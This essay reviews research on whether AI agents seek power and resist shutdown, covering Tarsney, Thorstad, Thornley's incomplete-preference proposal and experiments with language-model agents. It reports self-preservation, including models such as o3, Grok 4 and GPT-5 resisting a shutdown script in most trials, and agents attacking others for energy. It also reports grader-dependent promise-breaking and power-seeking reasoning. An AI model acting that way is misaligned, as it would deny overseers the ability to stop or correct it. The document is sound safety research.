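An agent that only reacts does none of this reasoning. Simon's organism, for example, would not build up a store however often its supply failed. A reactive agent will seek a means to its ends only if it has a drive for that means. Selection can produce such a drive, as in grey jays, which hoard raisins. Bryson's simulated animal ran from predators because it had a separate drive to do so. Neither animal needs to understand why its behavior is useful, so we can't conclude that an agent won't seek resources just because it doesn't plan.

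An agent can also learn to value the means to its ends. In reinforcement learning, the value of a reward spreads back to the actions that lead to it, though discounting limits how far. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can learn to fetch a spare battery long before it needs one, but with a factor of 0.5 the later benefit would barely affect its choice.

The agent must also come across the means while it is learning. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with agents rewarded for the items they hold at the end of a game of Montezuma's Revenge. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. DQN, a learning method from 2015, never leaves the first room, so no reward for the sword can change what it does. A method that explores further will take the key if the key carries the larger reward, and will leave to get the sword if the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli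 suggest that better training methods are more retargetable for this reason, and that retargetability is much of what makes them useful.

Competing drives may speed this up, since conflict between them seemed to make Dulberg and colleagues' agents explore more. An agent with competing drives might also discover sooner that one resource helps with all its needs. The experiment did not test for this, since the agents' supplies could not fail and the agents could not store anything.

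### Several goals, and a chance at absolute power

Thorstad addresses the strongest claim in the list, about how far an agent would go, by arguing that agents have several goals and rarely sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. An agent would disempower humanity for the sake of power only if it cared almost nothing about the consequences. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which may seek power without wiping out every competitor because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

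In both examples, one particular goal, concern for other people, holds the agent back. Having several goals is not enough to restrain an agent. A robot with drives for charge, coolant and clean floors has no reason among them not to rob a bank, and the money might help with all three.

Thorstad thinks that advanced AI systems probably will have such concerns, partly because language models understand moral instructions well. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, GPT-4o refused and gave the right reasons. This shows that the model can state the objection, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would act during a task, since the late version of o3 described earlier kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed its grader rewarded.

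Tarsney's results help to show when the restraint is likely to fail. Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict every such choice without information about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, does better in the first position, with an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. If only one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the second position is better, with an expected value of 1/2 rather than 1/3.

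Most outcomes satisfy an agent whose drives are each satisfied over a wide range, so it should mainly seek protection against a few bad outcomes, as the robot with two stored units does. But each additional drive makes it rarer for all of them to be satisfied at once. If each of ten independent drives is satisfied in 90 per cent of outcomes, all ten are satisfied in only 35 per cent.

The difference matters less as an agent gets closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer can do better than that, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects power-seeking to be most predictable in agents with a good chance of getting such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to pursue it. In a world of many powerful agents,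 where none can hope for near-absolute power, the thesis may be of little use for prediction. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximization throughout, but doubts the arguments that advanced AI must work that way.

The storage example shows how these exceptions apply to an agent whose drives are easy to satisfy. With two units stored, the robot's total expected cost is 0.028, so even absolute power could lower it by no more than that. If a failed attempt to gain power would bring the total to 1, the attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is below 2.8 per cent. A robot with mostly unmet needs and an expected cost of 0.7 would accept any chance of failure below 70 per cent.

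Suppose one of each robot's drives counts disempowering people as a loss of 0.1. The satisfied robot would never make the attempt, even if it were certain to succeed, because it could gain at most 0.028. The robot with unmet needs would still go ahead if its chance of failure were below 60 per cent. Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger for agents whose drives are nearly satisfied, because a slight concern for others is enough to stop them. It is weakest for an agent with a drive that nothing satisfies, because the possible gain has no upper limit and may outweigh any fixed concern for people.

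A robot with satisfied drives and no such concern is still dangerous if it is capable enough. It is restrained by the risk of failure, which shrinks as it becomes more capable. With the same drives, it would leave people alone if acting against them had a 10 per cent chance of failure, but not if the chance were 1 per cent.

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could have whatever toppings they suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not give way. A robot that wants a dependable supply of energy might build its own solar panels or take over the grid, and its need for charge gives it no reason to prefer the panels.

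## Safety designs that use bounded, ranked or incomparable objectives

A designer can choose an agent's drives and arbitration rule so that they restrain it, though merely having several drives doesn't reliably do so. One design gives every drive an upper limit. Another ranks obedience to a shutdown command above everything else. Elliott Thornley has proposed a third, which gives the agent no preference about when it shuts down.

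### Drives with an upper limit

An agent whose drives all have set points should stop when it has enough. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes eight small gridworlds built to test whether learning agents do this and can handle related problems. In one, the agent loses points if its food level goes below one threshold or above another. Another adds water, which cannot make up for missing food. Others add gold and silver, which have no upper limit, or food that stops regrowing if the agent eats it all. The agent trains and is tested on different layouts, so it can't succeed by memorizing a map.

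Pihlakas wants penalties that become much steeper as the agent moves further from safety. Suppose the penalty is the square of the distance from the set point. An agent ten units short of food but with enough water loses 100, while one five units short of each loses 50. If the penalty equalled the distance, both would lose 10 and the agent would have no reason to balance its needs.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave language models similar problems as text, without the map. At each step, the model read the current levels and its rewards, then replied with the amounts it would consume. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, small models that newer ones have long surpassed, in ten trials of 100 steps on each of four problems.

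Both models could usually keep a single quantity near its target. With two quantities, they often began well but then kept consuming one they already had too much of. In one trial, GPT-4o mini was 287 units over the target for the second quantity by step 28. From step 31 it mostly increased its consumption by five units at a time, from 15 units to 325 by step 99. It finished 10,978 units over the target.

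Another problem had two quantities with no upper limit, and each added unit of a quantity was worth less the more of it the model already had. The model could divide ten units between them at each step. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but by step 11 it was giving all ten to the first quantity. That quantity reached 1,076 while the other stayed at 154. An explicit hint to balance the two helped a lot, though in one trial GPT-4o mini still gave everything to one of them from step 6 on.

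Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may fall back on maximizing a single quantity, perhaps because their training combined different rewards linearly. They also suggest that models imitate their own earlier answers. Imitation seems to me the better explanation of the runaway trial, because a series like 15, 20, 25 is easy to continue. A model that had reduced its task to one quantity would also have let the other level drift, but at every step the paper prints from that trial, the model kept that level within ten units of its target.

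*BioBlue* prints excerpts from failed trials but gives no overall failure rate, so it is hard to judge how common these failures are. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern, since failures start at different steps and can favour either quantity. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the failed trials.

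In these tests the limits existed only in the instructions and rewards. If separate code blocked any consumption above the set point, the limit would not weaken over a long run. It would also survive further training, at least until the model could edit the code. A learned limit is more fragile because many tasks reward more output without an upper bound, and training on them could teach the agent to overshoot.

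An agent that plans is less likely to modify itself to remove its limits, because it would expect a version of itself without set points to overshoot the current ones. But it might still build a helper that has no limits, because the set points apply only to its own levels. Even with its limits intact, the robot that stopped at two stored units of energy had a reason to control its supplier.

### When obeying means dying

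Set points don't determine which drive should take priority when two conflict, such as staying alive and following an order. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) studied this conflict in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, using a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents compete for resources. Language models controlled agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used two units of energy, standing still used one, and a food source provided 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

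In the test of obedience, the prompt told an agent to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed an area of poison, and in that case the prompt warned that an agent stepping on the poison would die soon. These are the percentages of trials in which the agent complied:

| Model | Safe route | Poisoned route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 | 33 |
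| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 83 |

All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from about six trials.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives models something like a survival instinct. But an agent that cares only about the treasure also has a reason to refuse to cross the poison if it expects to die before reaching the treasure. That expectation may have been correct, since the three models that always complied got only about half as far north through the poison as they did on the safe route. The test also used poison instead of hunger, so it does not show how a need for energy affects obedience.

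A separate experiment used hunger but gave the agents no orders. Two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials and the two Gemini models did so in half, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the researchers added one sentence describing the agent as a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. A survival drive of fixed strength would not produce such a large drop, so the models seem to have been responding partly to the kind of situation the prompt described.

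### Obedience above everything else

A designer can settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the drives, much as subsumption gives a robot's higher layers priority over its lower ones. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a ranking can make a robot obey shutdown commands and still be useful. In their model, a person tells the robot either to shut down or to stay on. The robot then chooses whether to shut down and what to do about its task. They set three requirements:

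- when told to shut down, it never blocks the shutdown;
- when told to stay on, it never causes a shutdown;
- its preferences between tasks do not depend on whether it is on or off, and the reverse.

The last requirement makes the robot's utility a sum of two parts, one for being on or off and one for the task. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the robot can then meet the other two only if the value of being off depends on the command. A robot can easily fail to learn this dependence. If its training examples leave out the command, and most show people preferring it to stay on, it will learn to value staying on even when told to shut down.

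*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates this kind of preference with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but only until its owner asks it to let go.

The bonus for obeying must also outweigh anything the robot could gain by disobeying. Suppose the bonus is 10 and each extra task the robot could finish by disobeying is worth 3. The robot will obey if it could finish three extra tasks, worth 9, but not if it could finish four, worth 12. However large the finite bonus, enough extra tasks will outweigh it. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 3 is no larger than infinity plus 1, so the robot could no longer choose between tasks.

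Benavoli and colleagues therefore give each option two scores, one for obedience and one for the task, and the robot compares task scores only when the obedience scores are equal. This ranking violates continuity, as did the earlier rule that put safety strictly before food, but it meets all three requirements for any number of tasks.

The ranking works because obedience is all or nothing in this model. Every option that follows the command has the same obedience score, so the robot chooses between them by how well they do the task. If the top drive can never be fully satisfied, there are no such ties, and the lower drives don't affect the choice. In an example from the same paper, a robot with an absolute rule against killing refuses to drive out for coffee, because any car journey has some chance of killing someone.

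Obedience could cause the same problem if the robot also cared about commands it might receive later. Almost anything it did would slightly change its chance of hearing and obeying them, so it might spend all its time guarding its shutdown button.

### What a threshold gives up

Pihlakas describes a fix by Vamplew and colleagues that gives safety priority only until it reaches a set level. Suppose the robot treats any journey with at most a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone as safe enough. It can now fetch the coffee. But to save a second, it will also choose a route with a risk of 0.9 in a million over one with a risk of 0.1 in a million, because both are below the threshold. Over a thousand such journeys, the chance that it kills someone is about one in 1,100. If every route is above the threshold, the coffee again has no influence on what the robot does.

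This rule compares each option with a fixed level of risk, so it keeps preferences transitive, unlike the earlier rule that ignored small differences in risk. But it violates independence. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent, and the robot can take a slow route with no risk or a fast one with a risk of exactly 1 per cent. It takes the fast one. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the robot makes this trip or goes on a different errand with a 2 per cent risk, and it must plan its route before the toss. Its overall risk would be 1 per cent with the slow route and 1.5 per cent with the fast one, so it plans to take the slow route. If the toss then rules out the errand and the robot can choose again, it switches to the fast route. A robot that applies the threshold to each decision separately can take a 1 per cent risk every time.

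### Stating the ranking in words

Developers can prompt a language model to rank shutdown first, but a prompt doesn't build that ranking into the model. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

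A user prompt telling the models to comply reduced resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Even with a prompt stating that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", Grok 4 resisted in 2 per cent of trials. Benavoli and colleagues also report that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user prompt.

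Some of this resistance may have come from confusion. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that complying meant continuing to request the next problem. Thorstad also points out that none of the tasks involved significant harm, so the results are weak evidence of what models would do in a catastrophe. Still, a model that strictly ranked shutdown first and understood the instruction would never resist.

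Whether a real ranking would survive self-modification depends on what it covers. A robot that ranked its future obedience first would refuse any change that made it less obedient, but it might also spend all its time guarding its button. The ranking in Benavoli and colleagues' model covers only the current command, so it gives the robot no reason to protect its later obedience.

If the robot learned the ranking from examples, it may have learned only a very large weight on obedience, which further training could reduce. Benavoli and colleagues consider it more sensible to build in the priority on obedience and train only the values of tasks. A built-in priority should survive further training, but it requires keeping obedience separate from everything the robot learns, and a language model's training usually changes both.

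### When people cannot compare the options

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that safe AI must allow for incomplete preferences, but they mean the preferences of the people it serves. In another of their models, a robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person switch it off. If the robot is sure what the person wants and knows that the person sometimes makes mistakes, proposing the action first can only make the outcome worse, so the robot never does.

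People who choose between options they cannot compare will seem to make mistakes. Suppose someone has two concerns. Option X scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, while option Y scores 0 on the first and 9 on the second. If the first concern gets 60 per cent of the weight today, X wins by 6 to 3.6, but if it gets 40 per cent tomorrow, Y wins by 5.4 to 4. A robot that assumes the person judges everything on a single scale will treat the reversal as an error.

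Benavoli and colleagues prove that if a person has to choose between options they can't compare, a robot that is certain of its estimates may avoid supervision, even though the person is being reasonable. If people can answer that two options are incomparable, and are otherwise rational, asking them is never a dominated choice for the robot. The usual method of training language models on human preferences makes people pick one of two answers, so it doesn't record when they find the two incomparable.

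### No preference about when to shut down

Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to stop it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed.

For example, suppose a robot has a 50 per cent chance of being shut down at noon, after completing 5 units of work. Otherwise it works until evening and completes 10. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, its expected output is 7.5 units. If it gives up one unit of work to interfere with the button, the chance of a noon shutdown falls to 10 per cent and its expected output rises to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5 units. A robot that maximizes expected work will therefore interfere with the button.

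The robot would lose this motive only if it valued both shutdown times exactly equally. Any extra work available in the evening would give it a reason to delay shutdown, and extra work in the morning would give it a reason to shut down early. Thornley's further theorems suggest that useful agents will often have such preferences about when they shut down, but the theorems assume that preferences are complete.

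Thornley therefore proposes an agent that has no preference between runs of different lengths but prefers more work to less in runs of the same length. Slightly improving one run then doesn't make the agent prefer it to a run of a different length, just as an extra unit of charge did not settle the choice between (8, 2) and (2, 8). When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time, and rejects an option if another is better for at least one of those times and worse for none. In the example, interfering with the button leaves the robot with 4 units instead of 5 if it stops at noon, and 9 instead of 10 if it stops in the evening. The robot therefore leaves the button alone, however much interfering would reduce the chance of an early shutdown.

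Thornley's training method slightly changes ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent goes through a series of runs, and its reward for each depends on how well it did for a run of that length. The reward is smaller if the agent chose the same length earlier in the series. In a simplified version with two lengths, a perfect run earns 1, or 0.9 if it repeats a length. Choosing the long run twice therefore earns 1.9, while choosing each length once earns 2. An agent that cannot remember the previous run does best by choosing at random, which earns 1.95 on average.

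Thornley and colleagues used this method to train simple agents to collect coins in small gridworlds. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently whichever length they chose, and to choose between lengths nearly at random. This suggests that the reward works as intended, but results from such simple agents don't show whether a capable planner would learn the same preferences. An agent that chooses between lengths at random may still delay shutdown about half the time if delaying takes no effort, because the design prevents interference only when interfering makes the agent do worse at its task.

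It also does not cover damage that happens as a side effect. Suppose a faster route to work runs over the button's cable, and driving over it sometimes makes the button fail. The robot will take that route if doing so lets it do more work whether it stops at noon or in the evening. Nate Soares and colleagues, who described the shutdown problem in 2015, also wanted agents to repair broken shutdown buttons. A robot with no preference about when it stops would not give up any work to repair one.

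The same lack of preference could make a robot less useful. A robot that treated a breakdown as another shutdown would not spend time on maintenance whose only effect was to keep it running longer. Thorstad argues more generally that technical solutions to the shutdown problem substantially reduce performance.

Further training could easily remove this gap in the agent's preferences. If the reward depended only on the amount of work, an evening shutdown would earn twice as much as a noon shutdown, and the agent would learn to prefer the evening one. Developers would have to keep the penalty for repeated lengths in later training, or test afterwards whether the gap remained.

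The gap might not survive self-modification either. If the robot turned itself into an agent that resists shutdown, this would mainly change how long it runs, so it would not give up any work to make or prevent that change. But it would have a reason to accept the change if doing so also made it better at its task. Repeated choices might close the gap even without a deliberate change.
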